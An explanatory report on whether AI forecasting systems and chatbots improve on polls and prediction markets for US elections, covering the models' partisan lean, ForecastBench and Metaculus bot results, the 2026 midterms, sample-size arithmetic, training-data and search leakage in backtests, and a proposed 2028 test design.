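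Safety training, which teaches models to avoid offensive or controversial answers, may also make them prefer predictions that seem more socially acceptable. The models may also have produced a plausible story about the campaign instead of estimating a poll, even though the prompt asked for percentages. The prompt certainly affects the size of the lean, as it did for GPT-4o's simulated voters.

Some critics offer a simpler explanation, that the models lean left. *The AI Chatbots Are Rooting for Kamala* (Rowley, 2024) reports that The Free Press asked five chatbots which candidate had the "right" solutions to the main election issues and got almost unanimous answers. But a model could prefer Harris's policies and still accurately predict that half the country disliked her. If that preference had affected the predictions, Trump's predicted favourability should have been lower than in every poll,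 whereas it was higher than in three of the five.

More recent evidence also counts against a uniform lean. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same voter questions every day before the 2026 midterms. A typical question described a voter's main concern and asked which candidate fitted it best. The table compares candidates' leads in the chatbots' picks with their leads in the polls, in percentage points.

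| Race | Polls | Chatbots' picks |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska governor | Republican by 2.4 | Democrat by 7 |
| Alaska Senate | Democrat by 1.2 | Republican by 12 |
| Iowa Senate | Republican by 1.0 | Republican by 11 |
| Maine Senate | Democrat by 0.7 | Republican by 12 |
| Michigan Senate | Democrat by 1.8 | Democrat by 4.6 |
| Ohio Senate | Democrat by 4.6 | Democrat by 23 |

In most races, the picks were more one-sided than the polls, but they didn't always favour the same side. Because they are voting advice and depend on which issues the questions mention, they don't show what the same chatbots would have predicted. They do weaken the assumption that every model favours Democrats by a fixed amount that a forecaster could subtract.

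Parikh and colleagues recommend correcting models' predictions with equations fitted to past polls, combining them with current polls, and checking the errors for each candidate separately. Fitting the equations to past polls would remove much of the error but, as with Beauchamp's Twitter model, would also bring in the polls' own errors. Fitting them to election results instead would avoid that problem. But the 2024 data suggest subtracting 10 points or more for Harris and no consistent amount for Trump, so forecasters still wouldn't know how much to subtract for a new nominee in 2028.

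## Have stronger forecasting models added anything to polls and markets?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters in general forecasting contests. But few have clearly beaten market prices, and hardly anyone has tested them on elections. The November 2026 midterms are the closest available test for a presidential race, but they provide far more evidence about markets than about language models.

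### How the newer systems forecast

Most of the 2024 studies asked a single model a question and recorded its answer. The newer systems run models inside a program, often called a scaffold, that guides them through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) says using one feels much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive.

A system built by the company Cassi AI led the ForecastBench contest in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it works roughly like this:

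1. It splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves current documents and filters them for relevance and date.
3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

For a presidential race, the smaller questions might include who leads in each swing state and how far off past polls there have been.

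The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments for such systems, which it calls bots, and enters simple ones of its own for comparison. These use a news service to summarise recent articles, then give the model one prompt. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to, before it states a probability. One of these simple bots won the tournament in early 2025. The January to April 2026 tournament was the first in which none of them finished in the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of search in parallel and combined multiple forecasts.

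Combining forecasts from several bots improves accuracy, but adding weaker bots can reduce it. Metaculus compared bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, using a score that is zero when the two sides do equally well and negative when the bots do worse. The top bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 50 or more did clearly worse because they included weaker bots. One of the better bots includes Grok because its forecasts are less correlated with those of the other models. Combining forecasts can't correct an error that all the models take from the same polls.

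### Catching up with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from public data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier report from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the contest, put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best model and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The tests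 found no significant difference, but that does not show that the systems were as accurate as superforecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, raised several objections. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone and updated them little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The AI systems have answered different questions, so the contest adjusts for question difficulty. Some of the market questions also resemble the data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* added that GPT-4.5, an older model, had submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

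The published scores are also hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to the contest's scale, which depends on how hard the current pool of questions is. On the underlying measure, Cassi's system led the superforecasters by only about 0.005 Brier points. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

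Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring tournament, it also hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. The table gives the score of a team of leading bots against the professionals, with the latest result from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
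|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in both 2026 tournaments was small enough to be due to chance. Good Judgment's July post cited Metaculus as finding that professionals led "by a large margin", which was true through mid-2025 but not in 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer.

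Bots have also done well against the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of the bots.

These systems' general accuracy does not show how well they forecast presidential races. The Metaculus tournament's scores combine 17 subjects, of which elections are only one. Some election questions are also conditional, such as what a party's chances are if a particular person wins its nomination. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought that models were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

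### Beating the price and adding to it

A model that matched superforecasters would be less useful to an election forecaster if neither beat the market price, which anyone can look up. Dominus tested this on ForecastBench's market questions. The score for these questions is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market price's, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the price.

Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better, after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, two entries looked better than the market, Cassi's system by 0.022 and the median superforecaster by 0.017. Dominus estimates that about two would look better by luck.

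Dominus argues that these two results still deserve attention because others had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the contest's human benchmark from the start. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked highly on market questions, and Dominus then tested it on largely the same questions. The system's p-value of 0.004 therefore probably overstates the evidence that it can beat the market.

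The comparison is also harsh on the entries because they had the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the contest scored them against the price on the due date. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so an entry that copied the older price would count as worse than the market. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 69 beat the older price. Some of them may have looked up a newer price, but 34 also beat the due-date price, by margins that could be luck.

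Dominus did not test combinations. Both the *AIA Forecaster* report and Tiwari and colleagues found that a system less accurate than the market price can still improve the forecast when combined with that price. The AIA report also included a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, but that was too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

How much a presidential forecast would gain from a model depends on the weight the model deserves. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning is 60% according to the market and 70% according to the model. If the model gets a weight of one-third, as in the AIA mix, the combined forecast is about 63%. If it gets a weight of 0.03, which Tiwari and colleagues estimated for the busiest questions, the combined forecast is 60.3%. The smaller weight is more plausible for a presidential race.

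Forecasting models might add more in a close presidential race than ForecastBench's overall results suggest. About half of its market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which left little to predict. On average, entries did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, as it is in a close race. However, this pattern was much weaker among the strongest entries.

Forecasts of US interest-rate decisions show how a capable AI system can end up repeating the market. The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on past decisions from November 2024 onwards and found them about equally accurate. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" in forecasting the April 2026 decision. Good Judgment adds that before the September 2025 rate cut, its superforecasters were certain of a cut, while the market price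 was in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast was below 90%. A presidential race also has a prominent market price, which a system that searches the web will find.

Trading profits would be better evidence that a system has information that the market price doesn't reflect. In July 2026, Alexander described meeting the founder of an AI forecasting company who said that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the Kalshi exchange in seven months. If the bets were fair, the chance of doing that would be at most $35 divided by $2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. But if 57,000 people had tried, one could have succeeded by luck, and people who lost their $35 have less reason to talk about it. The profits could also have come from small markets on obscure questions, where prices are easier to beat than in a presidential race.

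### Polls and markets in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compares the final forecasts of FiftyPlusOne, a polling site, with those of its rivals and two prediction markets. Morris helped build FiftyPlusOne's model. The table shows each forecast's probability that Democrats would win and its Brier score.

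| Forecaster | House | House score | Senate | Senate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket (market) | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi (market) | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |
| The Economist | 92–93% | 0.005 | about 50% | 0.13–0.23 |
| Split Ticket | 92–93% | 0.006 | not given | not given |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 | not given | 0.13–0.23 |
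| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 | not given | 0.13–0.23 |

FiftyPlusOne graded its own forecasts, though the published probabilities make the scores easy to check. The larger problem is that Democrats won both chambers, so the ranking only orders the forecasters by their confidence in the Democrats. If Republicans had kept the Senate, FiftyPlusOne would have scored 0.62 and The Economist about 0.25, and the order would have reversed.

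Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts of control of Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from August to the election. But each day's forecast was about the same two outcomes, so these are not 95 separate tests. A model that was slightly more favourable to Democrats than Kalshi throughout would beat it every day or lose to it every day, depending on whether Democrats won.

Individual races provide more outcomes to score. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that a New York Times analysis found prediction markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near Election Day, as polls and forecasts went stale. FiftyPlusOne reports that the same analysis ranked its model first over the whole campaign, but concedes that markets were more accurate on individual races in the final days (Morris, *The New York Times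 finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, 2026).

The late advantage fits the idea that markets help when opinion changes after the last polls, as it did in 2016. The advantage may be smaller in a presidential race, because pollsters survey the main swing states until just before the election, while many House districts have few or no polls. The analysis did not test whether adding a market price improves a forecast.

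*Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) is more favourable to markets, finding that they largely beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. But it compares prices with polls, not with forecasts made from polls, and it counts winners in a selected set of contests. Markets had also done badly in some earlier elections. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report of big surprises that year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

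Human forecasters did slightly better than Polymarket in the 2026 Senate races. In *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), Good Judgment scored forecasts from the day before the election for 16 races. Its superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, against 0.101 for Polymarket. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, which was still undecided. If the Republican won, they would be 0.108 and 0.130.

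The company was also evaluating its own product, and a few races account for most of the gap. Superforecasters and Polymarket favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, and that race accounted for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' advantage. If he had lost, their lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. In Ohio and Michigan they were also more confident than Polymarket in Democrats who won. These successes are not independent, because results in different states tend to go the same way.

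Kansas is a better example of superforecasters reaching an estimate before the market did. On 26 October, they gave the Democrat, Adam Hamilton, a 52% chance, while Polymarket gave him 38%. By election eve, a week later, the figures were 55% and 53%. Hamilton won.

### The same disagreement in 2024

Markets also disagreed with poll-based models in the 2024 presidential race, with prices consistently more favourable to Donald Trump from mid-August, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). Trump won, and the polls had overstated Kamala Harris's support, so the markets' extra confidence in Trump improved on the models' forecasts in that race.

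In 2026 the markets gave Democrats lower chances than FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin did, and this time that made the markets less accurate. In September, *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* (Yglesias, 2026) argued that the markets broadly agreed with the polls and did not seem to add much to them. The markets may not have differed from the forecasters for the same reason in 2024 and 2026, since in 2026 they gave Democrats a better chance of winning the House than several other poll-based forecasters did. But if traders were adjusting for the polls underestimating Republicans again, the adjustment helped in 2024 and hurt in 2026.

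Morris and Marriner (2026), in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, noted on Election Day that a polling error like that of 2020 or 2024 could leave Democrats with 50 Senate seats, one short of a majority. Democrats won the majority, so the polls evidently did not miss that badly in the states that decided it. Trump was not on the ballot, as in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, so the result is limited evidence about the polls in a presidential year.

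The 2024 race also shows that a poll-based forecast can depend on more than polls. After the Democratic convention, Silver Bulletin's model subtracted one or two points from Harris's poll numbers because candidates often get a temporary rise after a convention. Her numbers stayed steady, so Trump's estimated chance went up for two weeks and then came back down. No market price or rival model showed the same movement. A language model compared with that forecast in early September could have appeared to add information just because it didn't include the adjustment. A fairer comparison would use several poll-based forecasts, or a simple one built from the polling average.

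### Chatbots with and without the polls

No contest organiser or forecasting company appears to have published scored AI forecasts of the midterms. The nearest thing is Wheeler's informal trial, in which six of ten chatbots switched to predicting a Republican Senate when they could no longer use polls and betting markets.

Without the polls or markets, all ten chatbots still favoured the Democrats to win the House, with probabilities from 68% to 92%. A forecaster could have made the same call from fundamentals, because the president's party had lost House seats in 18 of the previous 20 midterms and the Republican majority was narrow.

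History was less useful for forecasting the Senate, where Democrats needed to gain four seats and most of the Republican seats at stake were in Republican states. Without the polls and markets, the six chatbots that switched gave Republicans a 55% to 65% chance of keeping control, for Brier scores of 0.30 to 0.42, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. With the polls and markets, they gave Democrats a 62% to 65% chance of winning control, for scores of 0.12 to 0.14. Current information therefore helped most where the structural evidence favored the wrong party.

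Some of the errors made without the polls were factual. Meta's chatbot reasoned from the 2024 list of Senate seats, and in the governors' races one chatbot predicted that Democrats would gain Maine, which they already held. Part of the benefit of the reading material may therefore have come from its information about which seats were being contested, and an up-to-date list of seats might have corrected some of the predictions without any polls.

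Telling a chatbot not to use polls also doesn't remove their influence on its answer. Perplexity's chatbot, which searches the web by default, had access to current figures and still predicted a Republican Senate when Wheeler told it not to rely on forecasters. A chatbot might follow a poll it had seen while giving other reasons. A stricter test would control which documents the system could retrieve and use a model whose training ended before the campaign.

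Wheeler removed the polls, the markets and the forecasting sites together, so the trial can't separate their effects. He is also an openly partisan writer with his own forecasting site. He reports one set of answers from each chatbot, and repeating the question could have produced a split other than six to four. The chatbots were general-purpose, unlike systems such as Cassi's that break a question into parts and combine several forecasts.

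## How many elections would it take to know?

If the only test is who wins the presidency, it would take centuries to show that a signal adds a modest amount to the polls. Scoring vote margins and including other races could shorten the wait to decades. Tests on past elections avoid the wait, but they tend to overstate how much the signal adds.

### The arithmetic of a single race

Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 70%. One forecaster says 70% and another says 60%. If the candidate wins, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster is ahead by 0.07. If the candidate loses, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster is behind by 0.13. The average advantage is

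0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01.

That advantage has a standard deviation of about 0.09 from race to race. Over *n* independent races, the standard error of the average is 0.09/√*n*, so the advantage equals two standard errors at about 340 races, or more than 1,300 years of presidential elections. Even then, the better forecaster would have only about an even chance of showing a lead of two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 660 elections.

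If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the number of elections needed to show that it is better is 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the true chance and *d* is the difference between the forecasts. Halving the difference quadruples the number. If a language model moves a forecast from 60% to 63%, and 63% is right, it takes about 4,100 elections to show the improvement.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, did similar calculations for forecasters of different skill. They first worked out how long it would take a better forecaster to reach a 95% chance of having made more correct calls than a pundit who flips a coin to pick the winner.

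| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 95% | 6 | 24 |

FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four elections correctly, which corresponds to the 75% row.

They then assumed that one forecaster knew the favourite's true chance of winning, 89%. That forecaster would need seven elections to reliably beat someone who always said 50%, but 647 elections, or 2,588 years, to reliably beat a rival who always said 85%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that elections are independent and that nobody's skill changes.

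### How much do the states add?

A presidential election produces 51 results, counting the District of Columbia, so it may seem to provide 51 tests. But a forecaster who is wrong in Michigan is likely to be wrong in Wisconsin too. If each call has variance σ² and any two calls in the same election have correlation ρ, the variance of a forecaster's average accuracy over *N* states and *T* elections is

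σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*.

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, just as adding polls doesn't reduce the error they share. Dividing σ² by this variance for one election gives the number of independent results the states are equivalent to.

| Correlation between results | 7 swing states | 51 contests | 500 contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 51 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
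| 0.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Grimmer and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, drew thousands of years of election maps from it, and counted how many elections it took to distinguish that model from its rivals.

| Rival | Elections needed, state Brier score | Elections needed, error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
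| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | more than 1,000 |
| PredictIt (market) | 22 | 44 |

State scores shortened the wait considerably, but it was still at least 56 years. They also don't show which forecast is better for the country as a whole, because a forecaster can do well on average across the states and badly in the few that decide the election.

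Comparing states within one election cancels out any polling error they all share, so a single election can provide some evidence about whether a signal identifies the states where the polls will miss by more than usual. In 2024, though, the polls erred in the same direction in all seven swing states, and a signal that only ranked the states would not have predicted that shared error.

### Scoring margins and daily changes

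The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on The Economist's forecasts, thought the "decades to millennia" conclusion was overstated. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he argued that counting only wins discards most of the information, because forecasters also predict margins, and that a model that expected a Republican landslide in 1984 was plainly better than a coin. Grimmer and colleagues replied that it would still take 48 years to distinguish an 85%-accurate forecaster from a coin-flipper, and longer if the coin-flipper knew which elections were obvious.

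G. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, suggested in the same exchange that a "smarter pundit" who expects each state to vote as it did last time would be a fairer benchmark than a coin flip. Morris also wanted forecasters graded on how far their predicted vote shares were from the actual ones.

Margins help a great deal. In the earlier example, the polls' errors have a spread of 3 points and the signal's errors a spread of 5. If the two sets of errors are independent, adding the signal removes about 26% of the variance of the polls' error, and a regression would need roughly 11 elections, or 44 years, to detect that at two standard errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the signal removes 9% of the variance, and the regression would need about 40 elections, or 160 years.

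Gelman is right that forecasts beat coin flips, but a news index or a language model has to beat a polling average, which is much harder. Gelman agrees with the other side that past results can't separate one reasonable forecast from another, partly because the models and the conditions keep changing.

Researchers can check a forecast's daily updates without an election result. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) explain that a good forecast already includes every change the forecaster can anticipate, so nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. Statisticians call such a series a martingale.

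This limits how often a forecast should reverse itself. Suppose a candidate at 90% has a chance *c* of falling to 10% at some point and otherwise wins. Today's forecast has to equal the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their chances, so 0.1*c* + (1 − *c*) = 0.9, which makes *c* one in nine. If a model's forecasts fall from 90% to 10% more often than that, the model is overconfident. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) treats regular swings of that size as a sign of a faulty procedure.

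A researcher could use the same idea to test news tone. If today's tone predicts next week's change in a poll-based win probability, the forecast was leaving something out. A campaign provides a hundred or more days of data for this test. But the test measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a forecast that always stays at 50% would pass. Tone could also predict poll changes that come only from changes in who responds.

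The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed a related test in which an imaginary trader buys and sells contracts according to a model's forecasts. If the trader closes every position before the election, the profit depends on many price movements instead of one result. A profit would then show that the model predicted price changes, but not that the prices were accurate.

### Choosing the signal after the result

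Because waiting for more elections takes so long, researchers run backtests, which apply a method to past elections as if the results were unknown. But researchers usually know the results, and that knowledge can influence a backtest in many ways.

If a researcher tests 20 unrelated indices with no predictive value at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Five sets of outlets, four word lists, three time windows and two ways of treating neutral stories make 120 versions of a tone index. These versions overlap, so they aren't 120 independent tests, but reporting only the best one still exaggerates how well the index predicts results.

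Using a language model to label the news adds more choices, including which model to use and how to word the prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. When the human labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one in 94.4% of cases. When the human labels did show an effect, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68.3% of cases.

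Those figures describe what a determined researcher could do. An honest researcher who picked a reasonable setup with one of the best models still reached the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. Results close to the significance threshold were wrong up to about 70% of the time, and findings from a dozen elections are likely to be that close.

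Baumann and colleagues also found that tasks on which human coders agreed with one another were no safer. Close agreement between GPT-4o and human coders on news tone is therefore less reassuring than it seems. A small sample of human labels protected better against false findings, with an error rate of about 10% from 100 labels. They also recommend registering the model and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

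Unpublished failures have the same effect as unreported versions. If 100 people each invent a worthless signal and check it against the last five presidential winners, about three of the signals will match all five by chance. Those three will look impressive to a reader who doesn't hear about the others.

Contests between AI forecasters can reward luck in a similar way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a contest set in September 2024 with many questions about US politics in 2025. Because so many answers depend on who wins the presidency, a program that assumed one candidate would win would have about an even chance of doing extremely well, while a program that weighed both possibilities would almost never come first. Testing programs from several starting dates would prevent any single election from deciding the ranking.

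Careful forecasters can avoid much of this. FiftyPlusOne tested its 2026 congressional model on each past election using only the polls, ratings and fundraising reports available at the time, with settings learned from earlier elections. That produced about 100,000 weekly errors for individual seats, but FiftyPlusOne counts them as evidence from only about ten elections when estimating the model's uncertainty.

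### Models that remember the result

Backtests of a language model can also suffer from leakage, because the model's training text may describe the election it is supposed to forecast. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that leakage that moves a forecast halfway to certainty about the actual result gives three-quarters of the benefit of full leakage. For example, a forecast without leakage that gives the eventual winner 60% has a Brier score of 0.16. Moving it halfway to certainty raises the probability to 80% and lowers the score to 0.04. The paper also shows that the benefit is largest when the result surprised forecasters and the training text covered it heavily. Both were true of the 2016 presidential election.

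Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly stops it from using later information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. It closed only 48% of the performance gap between questions whose answers the models could have seen and questions that came after their training. For politics and geopolitics it closed 33%. Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal the leaks. Almost none of the explanations from models trained to reason at length contained forbidden information, yet these models had larger gaps than the others.

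Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September, scored 0.204. On later questions, which neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, so choosing between them by their 2024 scores would have meant picking the worse model.

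Another common safeguard is to compare a model's scores before and after its training ended, treating a sudden drop as evidence of memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier score relative to the crowd's forecasts. Models know more about the months close to the end of their training, and this legitimate knowledge can produce the same drop in scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers.

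A model's stated training cutoff isn't exact, either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 described the November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when prompted with a later cutoff date. The model may have guessed this from earlier reports that the meeting was planned. A model's release date is a safer limit on what it saw in training.

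Leakage can affect a tone index even if nobody asks the model for a forecast. *DatedGPT* (2026) scored old company headlines with models trained only on text from before the headlines appeared, and again with models also trained on later text. Training on later text increased the measured link between headline scores and share returns from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Scoring old campaign headlines, such as those about Michael Dukakis, carries the same risk.

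Detecting the advantage in a forecast is much harder. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used models' readings of US central bank statements and minutes to estimate economic growth over 50 quarters. Several models clearly remembered which years had been good, but their memory changed the size of the forecast errors by only a few percent, and the test couldn't reliably detect a change smaller than about 9%. A study of presidential elections since 1980 has only 12 results.

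Researchers can test directly whether a model has memorized outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives a model only a company and a date and measures its confidence about which way the outcome went. For elections, a researcher could name a state and a year and ask whether the Democrat did better or worse than the polls. Asking who won the presidency would be pointless, because every current model can answer that. Arunkumar and colleagues warn against using pure guessing as the baseline, because models that could not have been trained on the outcomes still scored up to 0.64 in their test, where guessing scores 0.5.

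A better solution is to use models whose training data ends before each election. The ChronoGPT family, which Arunkumar and colleagues used for comparison, has a version with training data ending on 31 December of each year from 1999 to 2024. A researcher could score the headlines of all seven presidential campaigns from 2000 to 2024, using the version from the end of the previous year for each campaign. These models are small, so their labels may be less accurate, and seven elections would still be a tiny sample.

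### Search results from after the date

Retrieval is a second source of leakage. Many backtests limit web searches to pages published before a certain date, as Pavlyshenko's study of the 2024 campaign did. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these date filters on about 390 resolved forecasting questions.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
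|---|---|---|
| Questions with a page containing major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since they first appeared. Others linked to newer stories beside an old article, or showed the wrong date. Even an omission could reveal the answer. For a question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

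El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 of the questions for which the search had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with pages that strongly leaked the answer. A researcher who trusted the date filter would have concluded that a model with little skill was very good at forecasting.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters search results by date, has a language model check each page for later information, limits the dates its other tools can reach, and blocks the sites that publish the answers. Even with a perfect filter, the ranking of the results could leak later information, because it reflects what people now find important. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that searching for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 brought up articles about US politics,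 although January 6 gained its political meaning only in 2021. Saving copies of pages during the campaign avoids most of these problems. When that isn't possible, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends listing the leaks that remain.

### Why a good record might not last

A signal could pass a fair test and still fail to predict the next election. Newspapers close, cable channels change owners, and readers move to podcasts and social media, so an index built on the outlets of 2016 may describe a different audience in 2028. Ordinary predictors also lose strength over time. FiftyPlusOne finds that incumbency helps congressional candidates less than it used to, and its model allows the weight on each such predictor to drift from one election to the next.

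Language models change faster. Forecasters must choose between an old model with a track record and a new one that is probably more capable but has never forecast a presidential election. A company can also replace a model during the campaign, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in October 2024.

Publishing a signal gives people a reason to manipulate it. In FiftyPlusOne's analysis of congressional polls since 1998, polls paid for by campaigns and partisan groups overstate their own side by about 2 points. Posts and web pages cost far less than polls, and a language model that searches the web may read them. Suppose a race is tied and a forecaster gives an online index a weight of 0.18, as in the example with a correlation of 0.3. A campaign that pushed the index up by 5 points would move the forecast margin by 0.9 points and its candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 62%.

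Signals can also come to depend on one another. FiftyPlusOne leaves prediction markets out of its model because traders already use forecasting models like it to set prices. It also excludes AI-generated polls, which it regards as predictions with no track record.

### A test for 2028

A sound test has to begin before the campaign does and produce a result that its designers can't adjust afterwards. It could run as follows:

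1. Before the autumn campaign, publish the list of outlets, their weights, the labelling rules, the exact prompts and the model version. Use a model that anyone can download, so that no company can change or withdraw it. If a newer model comes out, run it alongside the old one and report both.
2. Every day, save the articles and polls available at that moment. Have the model make one forecast from the articles with all polls, market prices and other forecasts removed, and another with them included. Repeat each request several times, and record refusals as refusals. Log a forecast from the polling average alone on the same day.
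3. Cover every state in the presidential race and every House and Senate race with enough polls to average. FiftyPlusOne's threshold for displaying an average, three polls from two different firms, would be a reasonable rule. Choose the races by that rule and not by how interesting they look.
4. Fix the scoring in advance. Use the error in the margin for a tone index, and both the Brier and log scores for probabilities. Compare each forecast that uses the signal with the one from the polls alone, and calculate the uncertainty by election year, not by race. State the smallest improvement that would matter.
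5. Publish the weight on the signal before the election, along with the forecast without it, so that readers can see exactly what the signal changed. FiftyPlusOne discloses typical weights for its House forecast, which by Election Day is about half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% expert ratings.
6. Release every result, including the failures, and repeat the test with the same rules in 2030 and 2032.

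Using congressional races would shorten the test considerably. If results within one year have a correlation of 0.2, even hundreds of races provide at most as much information as five independent ones. A signal that needs 40 independent results would then need eight federal elections, or about 16 years instead of the 160 needed with presidential races alone. If the correlation is 0.5, the test would take about 40 years.

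Including congressional races shortens the wait only if the signal works the same way in them as in presidential races, which Grimmer and colleagues doubt. Presidential candidates get far more coverage and polling, so a tone index that helps in a thinly polled House district may add nothing in Pennsylvania. Publishing the presidential results separately would at least show whether they point in the same direction as the congressional results.
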